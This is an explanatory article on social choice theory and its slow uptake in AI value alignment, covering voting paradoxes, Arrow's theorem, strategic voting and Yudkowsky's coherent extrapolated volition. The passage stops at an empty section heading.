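# Social choice theory and AI value alignment: the early work, its neglect and its revival

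## What social choice theory and value alignment each study

Social choice theory is the study of procedures that turn the preferences or judgements of individuals into a group decision. Its best-known early figures are two eighteenth-century Frenchmen, Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued over how to count votes. Its modern mathematical form dates from the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 doctoral thesis. Value alignment is the task of making an AI system act in accordance with human values. People disagree about values, so a system that serves more than one person needs a way to reach a single course of action from their conflicting views. Social choice theorists had analysed such procedures for decades, but people writing about how to align AI made almost no use of their work for more than ten years, until a handful of papers changed this between 2016 and 2018.

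### Why alignment calls for a group decision

AI companies commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose the output they prefer from each pair, and training pushes the model towards the kind of output they chose. The raters often disagree. If a user asks about a risky hobby, one rater may prefer a direct answer and another a refusal, and the model cannot give both. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) ask who judges the outputs, what criteria they apply and how the developer combines their judgements. Giving the model a written list of principles does not remove the problem, because somebody still has to decide who gets a say in the list.

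A developer who tries to avoid combining people's views still ends up using an aggregation rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines as any function from individuals' views to a collective decision. Copying the view of one fixed person is such a rule (theorists call it a dictatorship), and so is returning the same answer whatever anybody thinks. A developer who builds in their own values has therefore picked a rule, and so has one who pools everyone's ratings into a single dataset without thinking about it. Neither has a reason for choosing that rule over the others. Conitzer and colleagues warn that systems built on ad hoc combinations may marginalise whole groups of people and become a source of conflict between them.

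Some of the disagreement is about facts rather than preferences. A different body of theory applies to factual disagreement, starting from Condorcet's jury theorem on when majorities are likely to be right. Most of what follows concerns preferences.

### Two options

Social choice theory starts from a preference profile, the full list of every individual's ranking of the options. Even a small problem can allow thousands of aggregation rules. With three voters, two options and no abstentions, there are eight possible profiles, and if a rule may return either option or a tie for each of them, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 rules. Most are absurd, so theorists write down conditions that a decent rule should meet and then work out which rules meet them.

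Kenneth May settled the question for two options in 1952. He asked for a rule that works for every profile, treats all voters alike (anonymity), treats both options alike (neutrality) and responds to support in the right direction: if an option is winning or tied and some voters move towards it, it must win outright. May proved that majority rule is the only rule that meets these conditions, which leaves one of the 6,561. Every other rule breaks at least one condition. For example, giving some people heavier votes breaks anonymity, and requiring two-thirds support for a change breaks neutrality, which may be what a group wants when it has good reason to favour the status quo.

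### Nine voters and three options

With three options, sensible people can apply sensible rules to the same opinions and get different answers. Take nine voters with these rankings:

| | Four voters | Three voters | Two voters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First choice | A | C | B |
| Second choice | B | B | C |
| Last choice | C | A | A |

Brandt, Conitzer and Endriss (2012) present this profile in *Computational Social Choice* as a lunch at which four Dutchmen, three Germans and two Frenchmen must agree on one drink from milk (A), wine (B) and beer (C).

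Under plurality, each voter names one option, and the option with the most votes wins. A wins with four votes to C's three and B's two, although five of the nine voters rank A last.

A runoff is a second vote between the two options that led the plurality count, as in French presidential elections. B drops out, and its two supporters prefer C to A, so C wins by five to four.

The Borda count gives each option points for its position on each ballot, and the option with the highest total wins. Here an option gets two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a last. A gets 8 points from its four first places. C also gets 8, with 6 from the voters who put it first and 2 from those who put it second. B gets 4, 3 and 4 from the three groups and wins with 11.

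Condorcet's test compares the options two at a time. An option that wins a majority vote against each of the others is a Condorcet winner. Here that is B, which beats A by five to four and C by six to three.

In approval voting, each voter approves or rejects each option, and the option with the most approvals wins. The rankings above do not determine the winner, because they do not show how many options each voter approves. If everyone approves only their favourite, A wins with four approvals. If everyone approves their top two, B wins with nine. If the two voters who put B first also approve C while everybody else approves only their favourite, C wins with five.

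So A, B and C can each win, depending on the rule, without anyone changing their mind. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford online textbook, concludes that choosing the rule is itself a value judgement.

The Borda count and the head-to-head test agree here, but they can pick different winners, and people still dispute which to trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* retells an example of Condorcet's with 81 voters, in which A beats B by 41 to 40 and also beats C, while B has more Borda points than A (109 to 101). B has 39 first places and 31 second places, and A has the reverse. No points system can make A the winner unless it gives more for coming second than for coming first. Condorcet took this as an argument against points systems. The mathematician Donald Saari disagrees. He finds two sets of voters whose rankings each form a symmetrical cycle, and he argues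 that these opinions cancel out and should not affect the result. Removing them leaves 48 voters, of whom 28 put B ahead of A. Defenders of the Condorcet winner reply that it is the only outcome no challenger can overturn by a majority vote. Both arguments seem reasonable, and the dispute can't be settled from the ballots alone.

### Condorcet's paradox

A Condorcet winner does not always exist. Suppose one voter ranks A, B, C, another ranks B, C, A and a third ranks C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle, even though each voter's ranking is consistent. Whichever option the group picks, two of the three voters would have preferred the same alternative. The Borda count does not produce a winner either, since it gives each option three points.

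A cycle gives power to whoever sets the order of the votes. If these three voters first choose between two options and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins. With four options, the winner can even be one that every voter ranks below another option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on voting methods gives an example in which three voters rank the options B, D, C, A; A, B, D, C; and C, A, B, D. All three prefer B to D, but a chair can get D elected, with a two-to-one majority at each step, by putting A against B, then the winner against C, then that winner against D.

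How often cycles occur depends on how preferences are distributed among voters. If every possible combination of voters' rankings were equally likely, cycles would become more common as the number of voters and options grew. Real preferences are not distributed so evenly, and even small systematic departures from an even distribution can make cycles much rarer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social choice.

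### Arrow's theorem

Before Arrow, writers on voting mostly proposed a rule or found fault with somebody else's. Arrow instead considered all possible rules for turning individual rankings into a group ranking and asked which of them meet a short list of conditions. In their now standard form there are five:

- The rule gives a result for every possible profile, however strange the preferences in it (universal domain).
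- The result is always a consistent ranking of all the options, perhaps with ties and never with a cycle (ordering).
- If everybody strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group (the weak Pareto principle).
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how individuals rank those two against each other (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- There is no individual whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever everyone else thinks (non-dictatorship).

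Arrow proved that with three or more options, and a finite number of voters, no rule meets all five.

Independence is the hardest condition to get used to. Plurality voting violates it, as the nine voters show. When the options are ranked by first places, A leads B by four to two. If the three voters who rank the options C, B, A swap their top two, B leads A by five to four, even though none of the nine has changed their mind about A and B. The Borda count also violates independence. Pairwise majority voting satisfies it and every other condition on the list except ordering, which it violates when it produces Condorcet's cycle.

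*Introduction to Computational Social Choice*, by Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues, gives a short proof that uses Condorcet's cycle. A set of voters is decisive if, for any pair of options, the group ranks one above the other whenever every voter in the set does. The electorate as a whole is decisive, by the Pareto principle. Suppose a decisive set of two or more voters is divided into Reds and Blues. The Reds rank A, B, C, the Blues rank B, C, A, and everybody outside the set ranks C, A, B. Reds and Blues all put B above C, so the group does too. If the group also puts A above C, the Reds have prevailed against everyone else. If it does not, then C is at least level with A, and since B is above C, consistency forces B above A, a view that only the Blues hold. Either way, one colour has prevailed alone on some pair. A preliminary step, which uses independence and the Pareto principle, shows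 that voters who can do this for one pair can do it for every pair, so that colour is decisive by itself. Repeating the division eventually leaves a single decisive voter, who is a dictator.

### What the theorem leaves open

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that receive only rankings, must handle any set of rankings, and must always return a complete and consistent ranking. This is narrower than the reading of the political scientist William Riker, who took the theorem as proof that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. The theorem also doesn't imply that every election goes wrong. Majority voting among the nine voters above ranks B first, C second and A third, with no cycle.

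One way out is to collect more information than rankings, which leave out how strongly people feel. Arrow left this out on purpose, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. Amartya Sen later extended the framework to let people report numbers, and found that numbers alone do not help. Suppose I rate two options 3 and 1, and you rate them 0 and 1. My preferred option has the higher total, 3 to 2. But if your scale has no fixed relation to mine, you could equally have written 0 and 10, and then yours would have the higher total, 11 to 3. The numbers help only if one person's strength of preference can be compared with another's. Utilitarian rules that add people's utilities rely on such comparisons. John Harsanyi's theorem on weighted sums of utilities also starts from richer information than rankings.

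If voters grade each option "good", "acceptable" or "terrible" and the group ranks options by their median grade, the result satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), voters must mean roughly the same thing by the labels. If their thresholds for each grade may differ widely, grades carry no more information than rankings, and an impossibility result closely related to Arrow's applies.

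Another way out is to give up universal domain, on the ground that some profiles will not arise. The most useful case is the single-peaked profile, in which the options lie along a line, such as tax rates from low to high, and each voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, majority cycles cannot occur and the median voter's favourite is a Condorcet winner. The nine voters' rankings are all single-peaked when the options are ordered A, B, C, and the median voter, fifth from either end, favours B. No order makes the rankings of Condorcet's three voters single-peaked, because each option is somebody's last choice. Single-peaked preferences are plausible when everyone cares about the same one thing, but there is less reason to expect them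 for a question about AI behaviour that involves both frankness and privacy, for example. Some evidence from organised public deliberations suggests that discussing an issue brings people's preferences closer to this pattern.

Arrow's problem does not entirely disappear when a group needs only one decision and not a complete ranking. Conitzer and colleagues point out that a similar theorem holds for rules that name only a winner. Brandt and colleagues trace the problem to a demand for consistency between longer and shorter menus. If some of the options chosen from a long menu are still there when the menu shrinks, exactly those should be chosen again. Plurality fails this test, because A wins among the nine voters but loses to B by five to four once C is removed. The Roman senator Pliny the Younger described a real case in 105 AD. In a trial before the senate, acquittal had the most supporters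 until an advocate of the death penalty withdrew that proposal and its supporters backed banishment, which won. Arrow's problem remains for a group that insists on consistency, but a group that can accept choices that depend on the menu in this way has many non-dictatorial rules to choose from.

Finally, one can drop independence while keeping rankings as the only input and allowing every profile. Nearly all familiar voting methods, including the Borda count, do this. Conitzer and colleagues describe dropping independence as the general lesson of the literature for anyone who works with rankings and wants no dictators or vetoes. Relaxing the ordering condition looks less promising. Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that if one still forbids cycles of strict preference but lets ties behave inconsistently, the remaining rules give each member of some group a veto.

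### Voters who misreport

So far every voter has been honest. Under plurality the winner is A, which is the last choice of the three voters who like C best. If those three claimed that B was their favourite, B would win, and they would prefer that. Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved a general result about rules that accept every profile, always name exactly one winner and allow at least three options to win. Unless such a rule is a dictatorship, there is some profile in which a single voter can get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

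Voters can easily manipulate the Borda count by misreporting their preferences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Arrow, one voter ranks A, B, C, D and two others rank B, A, C, D. Candidates get four points for a first place, three for a second, two for a third and one for a last, so B beats A by 11 to 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom of the ballot, B falls to 9 and A wins. Borda reportedly replied to this complaint that he had meant his scheme for honest people.

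The theorem shows that opportunities to cheat exist, but not that people will find them. A manipulator needs to know a good deal about the other ballots, and can end up worse off after a miscalculation. If all four voters who favour A in the nine-voter profile tried the same trick and put B last, the Borda winner would be C, their least favourite option, with 12 points. There are no opportunities to cheat when there are only two options and the majority decides, or when preferences are single-peaked and the rule picks the median voter's favourite.

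### Computational social choice

A further possible defence came from computer science. In the late 1980s John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick showed that under some voting rules, working out how to cheat is a computationally hard problem, of the kind for which nobody knows an efficient general method. But under some rules, finding the winner is just as hard even when everyone votes honestly. Kemeny's rule, for example, returns the ranking that agrees with as many of the voters' pairwise preferences as possible. Computing that ranking is hard in this sense even with four voters, once the list of options grows long.

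These papers started computational social choice, the branch of computer science that studies voting and other aggregation procedures as algorithms. Only scattered work followed in the 1990s. Many AI researchers took up the subject in the early 2000s, and by 2005 papers on it appeared regularly at the major AI conferences. The field got its name from a 2006 workshop in Amsterdam, which became a biennial series. The *Handbook of Computational Social Choice*, published in 2016, is its standard reference.

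Social choice research had ties to AI from early on, but it dealt with particular kinds of problems. Brandt and colleagues wrote about "societies" of software agents that have their own objectives and need to reach joint decisions, and about merging the results of several search engines into one list. In the handbook's opening chapter, Brandt and colleagues add group recommendations and crowdsourcing, and observe that low-stakes settings make a good testing ground because a designer can switch voting rules there far more easily than a country can. As late as 2024, Conitzer and colleagues wrote that many researchers in the field belonged to the AI community but that little of their work yet dealt with aligning modern AI systems.

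## Coherent extrapolated volition and other proposals before 2015

The best-known early plan for aligning an AI with everybody at once came from outside the social choice community. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) asked what people should tell a superintelligence to do if they could make it do anything they chose. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) and expected such a machine to shape the whole future of the species. He did not think its programmers deserved a bigger vote on that future than anyone else, and he did not trust them, or himself, to write down the right moral principles at the first attempt. He proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in which the AI acts on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought longer, where those wishes agree. Muehlhauser and Helm later used a series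 of thought experiments in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* to argue that it is hard to specify what we want.

The essay is a sketch, written partly in deliberately poetic language, and it leaves out the engineering. But it outlines an aggregation rule, in which the AI takes the views of billions of people, changes them in certain ways, and combines them into one course of action.

### Models of people instead of ballots

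CEV starts from models of people's minds rather than from ballots, as a voting rule does. Yudkowsky explains why with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because he would ask for that box if he knew where the diamond was. To work this out for everybody, the AI needs a model of each mind that is detailed enough to predict how the person would respond to new knowledge and further thought. That might require a complete readout of the brain, or much cruder information might be enough. Yudkowsky points out that a population can be easier to predict than a person. An AI that could not predict what one individual would conclude might still be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposition.

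Nobody fills in a ballot, so nobody can submit a false one, and the kind of manipulation that Gibbard and Satterthwaite studied mostly disappears. (People could still try to change themselves, or their numbers.)

The models cover all of humankind. Yudkowsky defends this by imagining programmers from al-Qaeda who sincerely fear making a mistake, and asking what they would advise an atheist American who was building the same machine. They could not expect the American to extrapolate only Muslims, so they would have to recommend something general, such as including the whole world. Yudkowsky says he follows the advice he would want them to follow.

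### How extrapolation changes the profile

The AI then predicts what people would want if they changed in several ways. "Knew more" corrects mistakes like Fred's. "Thought faster" also covers thinking better. For example, someone might plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would have found a much simpler way after another week's thought. "Were more the people we wished we were" deals with desires that people would disown. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others. If the AI looks inside Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve, but believes hatred never justifies killing, it leaves the killing out of his volition.

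"Had grown up farther together" is the most interesting of these changes for social choice. Yudkowsky does not want the AI to extrapolate each person as if they had made all their decisions alone in a padded cell, so it must also predict how people would influence one another. Arrow's framework takes individual preferences as fixed, whereas the modelled people in CEV argue with each other and change their minds before their wishes are combined. This resembles deliberation before a vote, which, as mentioned earlier, sometimes brings preferences closer to the single-peaked pattern that rules out majority cycles. But that evidence comes from real people in organised discussions, so it offers only weak support for expecting the same of a simulated humanity.

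Yudkowsky expects extrapolation to remove much disagreement, because many disputes rest on factual errors, poor reasoning or impulses that people would rather not have. He adds that hatreds tend to cancel out, as when Israelis and Palestinians hate each other, while the goodwill of people like Gandhi or Martin Luther King extends to everyone and adds up. This seems more like a hopeful guess about human psychology than an argument. Extrapolation could also increase disagreement, and he concedes that the wish to become a better person can make someone's volition harder to predict.

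### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky defined three quantities that affect how far the AI should rely on an extrapolated wish. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

Spread is unpredictability in a person's volition. For example, your volition about bananas has spread if the AI can predict only that you have a 30% chance of wanting one tomorrow.

Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would not want a banana if you got it but would complain indignantly if you didn't. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later restatement of the idea on the explanatory website Arbital, describes a related problem. Some people, offered pizza toppings two at a time, prefer onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions, which is Condorcet's cycle within one person's preferences. One suggestion there is to offer such a person all three and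 go by what they pick. Arrow's theorem assumes that each individual has a consistent ranking, whereas CEV has to start from preferences that may be inconsistent.

Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to your present self. At a short distance, you would readily agree with it. At a medium distance, you would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, you would find it incomprehensible.

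### Why blocking is easier than acting

Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement between many people's extrapolated volitions, where those volitions have little spread or muddle and face no strong disagreement. Coherence increases as more people agree and as they support the wish with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. It decreases as more people disagree, though muddled opposition reduces it less.

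The AI needs a great deal of coherence to steer humanity into one narrow slice of the possible futures, but much less to rule out such a slice, because nearly everything else remains possible. Distance, muddle and spread weaken the case for an action faster than the case for a veto. Suppose there is an 80% probability that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot grasp. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

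This deliberately gives up neutrality, in the sense of May's theorem, as a two-thirds requirement does, because the AI treats "do it" and "don't do it" differently. That makes sense if the main danger is that a powerful machine will do something irreversible because of a misunderstanding. It makes less sense for people in terrible situations who need the machine to act.

Requiring strong agreement can also prevent cycles if the threshold is high enough. Yudkowsky does not discuss this, but it is easy to show for a simplified version of CEV in which the AI ranks one option above another only if more than a certain share of people do. A cycle among three options consists of three pairwise preferences, and a person with a consistent ranking can hold at most two of them. The shares of people holding each preference therefore add up to at most 200%, so they cannot all exceed two-thirds, and a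 threshold of two-thirds rules out such cycles. By the same reasoning, ten options need a threshold of 90% and a hundred options need 99%. With a 99% threshold, 1% of people can stop the AI from forming a preference, and on most questions it would probably have none. Arrow's theorem does not apply to this version of CEV because it does not always produce the complete ranking that Arrow required.

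### Sixty per cent against ten

Yudkowsky says that coherence is not simply a majority vote, since a strong, unmuddled preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference held by 60%.

He gives no formula. One way to illustrate the idea, though not his method, is to multiply the share of people on each side by the strength of their preference on a scale from 0 to 1. If the majority is 60% of people with a strength of 0.1, and the minority is 10% with a strength of 0.9, the totals are 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the minority prevails. With these shares, it prevails whenever its members care more than six times as strongly as the majority's. If blocking is easier than acting, a smaller difference is enough. For example, if opposition worth half the support were enough for a veto, the minority's members would need to care only three times as strongly.

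The result depends on the two strengths having the same unit. Suppose somebody records the minority's strength as 0.45 instead of 0.9, and halves all of those people's other numbers too. They still rank everything in the same order and would make the same choices, including choices between gambles. But their total is now 0.045, and the majority wins. This is again the problem of comparing strength of preference between people, and Yudkowsky does not solve it. He names two sources of strength, emotion and settled philosophy, which makes the comparison harder because it is unclear how a furious person should compare with a calm one who has held the same conviction for forty years.

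### The search for a common scale

Early critics mostly had other worries. Bill Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, welcomed the removal of undefined terms such as "good" and "mistaken" from the institute's earlier guidelines, but objected that the new theory discounted the politics that would come before superintelligence. Yudkowsky discouraged arguments over what goals an AI should have. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, searched Google Scholar for discussions of social choice in work on CEV and found only a brief one, by Nick Tarleton (2010), in a paper also called *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Tarleton presented CEV as an alternative to programming a particular moral theory into a machine and described parts of it that remained underspecified.

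Many of CEV's readers were on the online forum LessWrong, which a search of academic papers would miss. In a September 2011 post there, *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, lukeprog (2011) asked how an AI should combine people's preferences if extrapolation has worked and everyone agrees about the facts, but their preferences still differ. The procedure had to meet conditions much like Arrow's, which is impossible if the AI has only rankings. As a way around this, lukeprog proposed that brains encode the strength of preferences as well as their order, and do so in a natural unit, the number of electrical impulses that neurons fire per second.

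Sen had found that numerical utilities alone do not avoid Arrow's theorem, so this argument depends on measuring everyone's utilities in a common unit. Wei Dai, another regular on the forum, replied that economists usually infer a person's utilities from choices, and that choices do not determine the scale. A brain may use one scale internally, but Wei Dai thought it morally indefensible to weigh people by it. This seems right, because even if one person's neurons fire twice as fast as another's, it does not follow that their wishes should count double. A further commenter asked what would stop people from rewiring themselves to multiply all their utilities by a hundred, which would leave their own decisions unchanged but give them far more influence over everyone else's. lukeprog admitted having no solution to the scaling problem and said that it was beyond the scope of the post, which was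 about Arrow's theorem.

An anonymous follow-up, *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), cited a 1977 theorem by Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler. The theorem extends Arrow's result to utilities that have no common scale, provided that the aggregation rule is continuous, which means roughly that tiny changes in people's utilities do not make the result jump. The poster inferred that an AI would have to model human preferences without assuming continuity. This seems to confuse two assumptions with similar names, since the theorem requires continuity of the aggregation rule, not of people's preferences. The replies identified the real difficulty, which is that an obvious way to create a common scale, setting everyone's worst option to 0 and their best to 1 before adding up, makes the result depend on which options are on the list.

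Suppose two people rate A at 10, B at 8 and C at 0, and a third rates B at 10, C at 5 and A at 0. Rescaling each person's ratings to run from 0 to 1 gives A a score of 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 and B a score of 0.8 + 0.8 + 1 = 2.6, so B wins. If C, which had no chance of winning, is removed, B becomes the first two people's worst option and drops to 0 for them, and A wins by 2 to 1.

Yudkowsky joined this discussion and asked what would go wrong if the AI simply added up people's utilities and ignored the problem of scale. Others answered that it might create a "utility monster", a being whose utilities are so large that they outweigh everybody else's. One reader compared the incentive to become such a being to the incentive to stuff ballot boxes. Yudkowsky agreed that the choice of scale was the big issue and suggested imagining an auction in which every party has the same amount to spend.

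This would give the strengths in the 60-against-10 example a definite meaning. Suppose each of a hundred people has 100 coins to spend across all the questions the AI will ever settle. If the sixty spend 10 coins each on this question and the ten spend 90 each, the minority wins by 900 to 600, the same ratio as before. No one can become a utility monster, because no one has more than 100 coins. Yudkowsky also used the auction to argue that independence of irrelevant alternatives is not such a sensible demand. If people may pay to prevent an option as well as to bring one about, removing a losing option frees the coins its opponents were spending against it. They can spend those coins elsewhere, which may change the result, and he sees nothing wrong with that. The auction still builds in a moral judgement, since it treats a person with one overriding concern as caring more about it than a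 person with ten equally serious concerns cares about each of them.

Arbital mentions a related idea, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which delegates bargain and can concentrate their limited influence on the questions they care about most. Bostrom designed it for a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. Applied to CEV, it would let a small group that strongly opposes cruelty to animals prevail over a large majority that hardly cares.

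Bargaining has its own weakness, which Yudkowsky acknowledged in a note added in 2023, crediting Thomas Cederborg. The outcome depends on what happens if there is no deal. In Bostrom's original version, a randomly chosen delegate then becomes dictator. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everybody else, and hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. If the other 99% all want heaven, having no deal is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to them. That is worse than getting nothing, so they would give the 1% the entire future in exchange for being spared. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who could miss this, potentially including himself, was not fit to implement CEV.

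### Gaining weight by making copies

Giving each person equal weight requires deciding what counts as one person. In 2010 Wei Dai told a story in which Dr. Evil learns that CEV will start in a week and will give every human mind the same weight. He has the technology to turn his brain into a computer program, so he makes a trillion copies of himself. He gives each copy a slightly different experience so that the AI cannot dismiss them as duplicates, but they are still similar enough to compress into very little storage space. The rest of humanity, about seven billion people, then has less than 1% of the weight.

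Readers proposed several repairs, and each has a drawback. The AI could count very similar minds as one, but then a billion people who think alike would also lose most of their votes. It could count only the people who were alive at some earlier date, but somebody has to choose the date, and some groups had already grown faster than others before it. Wei Dai suspected that the idea of adding up preferences was itself wrong, and he was not looking for a repair. Voting theory usually takes the list of voters as given, so neither Arrow's conditions nor May's help here.

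### When wishes do not cohere

Where CEV has too much spread and muddle, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave the question open rather than guess, and to call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way. He accepts that humanity might want nothing in particular. The programmers may allow for a little flexibility in advance. The AI could extrapolate further to see whether people's wishes then converge, and after that try the steps in one other order, but if this fails too it should stop.

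Partial disagreement is a smaller problem. Yudkowsky guesses that people would want the AI to give civilisation "emergency first aid" and leave the rest to them, which would require agreement on only a few urgent things. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want to avoid extinction caused by a machine that turns all matter into paperclips, so the AI should prevent it. But people will never agree on pizza toppings, so the AI should leave that choice to them. There is also a simple aggregation rule for cases where somebody has to lose. Someone who can bring only one kind of juice to two people should choose one that both like. If there is none, they should toss a coin to decide who gets their way, then choose a kind that person likes and the other does not much mind.

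This works for juice because neither person's choice harms the other. It is harder when one side thinks the other's preferred outcome is monstrous. Yudkowsky considers a world in which 80% of people turn out to be thoroughly selfish even after extrapolation. They might vote to exclude the other 20%, or to let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them. He admits that CEV as he understands it does not rule this out. He refuses to write a bill of rights into the first version because he expects at least three of any ten rights he wrote down would be wrong. As a safeguard, he proposes a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the outcome before the AI acts on it and can only say yes or no. The programmers can switch the machine off but must not steer it, and he would allow them about three attempts, so that they cannot keep trying versions of CEV until they like the result.

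He also considered giving each person's volition power over only that person's own life, with no collective decision. He objected that this could never be undone. A collective procedure could return power to individuals, but separate individuals would have no way to change the rules governing how they interact, so the programmers would have to get those rules exactly right for all time.

The same concern with keeping options open led Yudkowsky to revise the essay two days after writing it. CEV was to be only an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure whose main task is to find out what procedure people would prefer instead. He now worried that his own rules about coherence and influence would get in the way of replacing it, because if changing the rules requires a compromise, people can hardly ever get rid of the requirement to compromise. He therefore moved those rules out of the core proposal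 and suggested that a sufficiently strong win might be allowed to rewrite everything, but he did not say how strong. Elsewhere in the essay he speaks of a majority of extrapolated volitions deciding such things, although he has denied that coherence is a majority vote. The essay is thus least definite about how to choose the next rule, which is its most important decision. Yudkowsky knew that making this choice would itself require some initial rule, and Baum later made the point central to his critique of CEV.

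Yudkowsky replies that even if this seems arbitrary, it may not matter, because different reasonable starting points might all lead to the same result. He would also accept several different results, each stable and satisfactory by its own standard, "as long as we end up in a Nice Place to Live". He notes that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window might also change the course of history.

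This is a fair reply to someone who reads Arrow's theorem as proof that CEV is impossible. A rule can break one of Arrow's conditions and still produce good results, and avoiding a catastrophe doesn't require finding the single correct rule. But the reply depends on the assumption that all the outcomes reasonable rules might produce are good. Among the nine voters discussed earlier, plurality chose the option that five of them ranked last. Any of the three drinks would have been acceptable at lunch, but the stakes are higher in Yudkowsky's example of the selfish 80%.

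### Bottom-up ethics

A second group of writers came to aggregation by considering much more modest machines. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) discussed driverless trains, household robots and the bank computer that had blocked Allen's credit card while he was driving from Texas to California. They wanted such systems to take ethical considerations into account, and they distinguished two ways to design them. In the top-down approach, the designer programs in a moral theory, such as utilitarianism. In bottom-up ethics, the machine learns its ethics from experience and from other agents instead of being given rules.

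Wallach (2007) traces the bottom-up approach to evolutionary theory, developmental psychology, theories of learning and the ordinary engineering practice of adjusting a system until it does what one wants. If evolution gave humans some of their moral tendencies, a programmer might be able to evolve similar ones in artificial agents, though evolving any complex agent in a computer is difficult. Or a machine might acquire morality gradually, as children do. Allen and colleagues thought this could be the most practicable route, but said the process is not very reliable even with children.

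They knew that people disagree about morality and advised designers to consider whose values they were building in, but they left open how a machine should accommodate the differences. *Artificial Morality*, an earlier paper by Allen, Smit and Wallach, discussed strategies for building artificial moral agents and the standards of success that suit each one. According to Baum, who quotes from the paper, one bottom-up strategy is to train or evolve agents that imitate "morally praiseworthy human behavior". Somebody must decide which behaviour is praiseworthy, and if the examples come from many people, the machine ends up with some combination of their views. Baum concludes that bottom-up ethics has the structure of social choice, even though its advocates did not describe it that way.

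A technical setting that nobody thinks of as ethical can determine the aggregation rule. Suppose five teachers rate how acceptable a certain white lie is, from 0 to 10, and give it 0, 0, 2, 5 and 8. A program trained to minimise its average squared error will settle on the mean, which is 3. One trained to minimise its average absolute error will settle on the median, 2, and one trained to be exactly right as often as possible will settle on 0. The programmer may have picked the error measure out of habit, but it determines whether the program rates the lie as completely unacceptable or only rather bad. A teacher who supplies twice as many examples as the others will also usually have twice the weight.

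The "Moral Turing Test" that Allen and colleagues discuss has a similar gap. A judge reads pairs of descriptions, one of something a human did and one of something a machine did, and the machine fails if the judge can pick it out more often than chance. Allen and colleagues worried that matching humans might be too low a standard. One could also ask which humans the machine should match, because a machine that behaves like a typical member of one community may stand out immediately in another.

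In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik find that both fields involve aggregation, but of different kinds. Machine ethics typically combines moral considerations and deals with uncertainty about them, while value alignment tends to combine different people's views, often implicitly.

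## Why the two fields stayed apart

Baum called it "remarkable" that the people who wanted an AI to follow everybody's views had written so little about how to combine them. Baum's Google Scholar search covered work on bottom-up ethics as well as CEV, and found only Tarleton's brief discussion. The journal received Baum's paper in July 2016 and accepted it in September 2017, so the search covers at most about thirteen years of writing on CEV.

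Baum doesn't list the search keywords. The search would have missed the arguments on LessWrong, and it might have missed authors who discussed fairness between people without using the phrase "social choice". Baum was also looking at two proposals, not at AI research in general, where computational social choice was doing well. So the search supports a fairly narrow claim, that academic writers on CEV and bottom-up ethics hardly used social choice theory.

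The gap lasted well beyond 2017. In 2024 Conitzer and colleagues, a group of twelve that included voting theorists and alignment researchers, still described the communities they were writing for as "so far mostly disjoint". This was an informed impression rather than a count, and they had some reason to stress how little work existed because they were calling for more. They did cite four recent papers that applied social choice to RLHF. In lecture slides, Conitzer (2023) had traced the social choice approach to machine ethics through a few papers from 2017 to 2019.

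Baum (2024) observes in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that calls for AI to follow society's combined values had meanwhile become common. People can easily make such calls without considering how to combine those values. Research on that question has since grown enough to fill a survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026).

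People rarely write down why they did not consult a neighbouring field. Some of the explanations below come from what researchers wrote at the time, but others are later guesses.

### Planning the victory party

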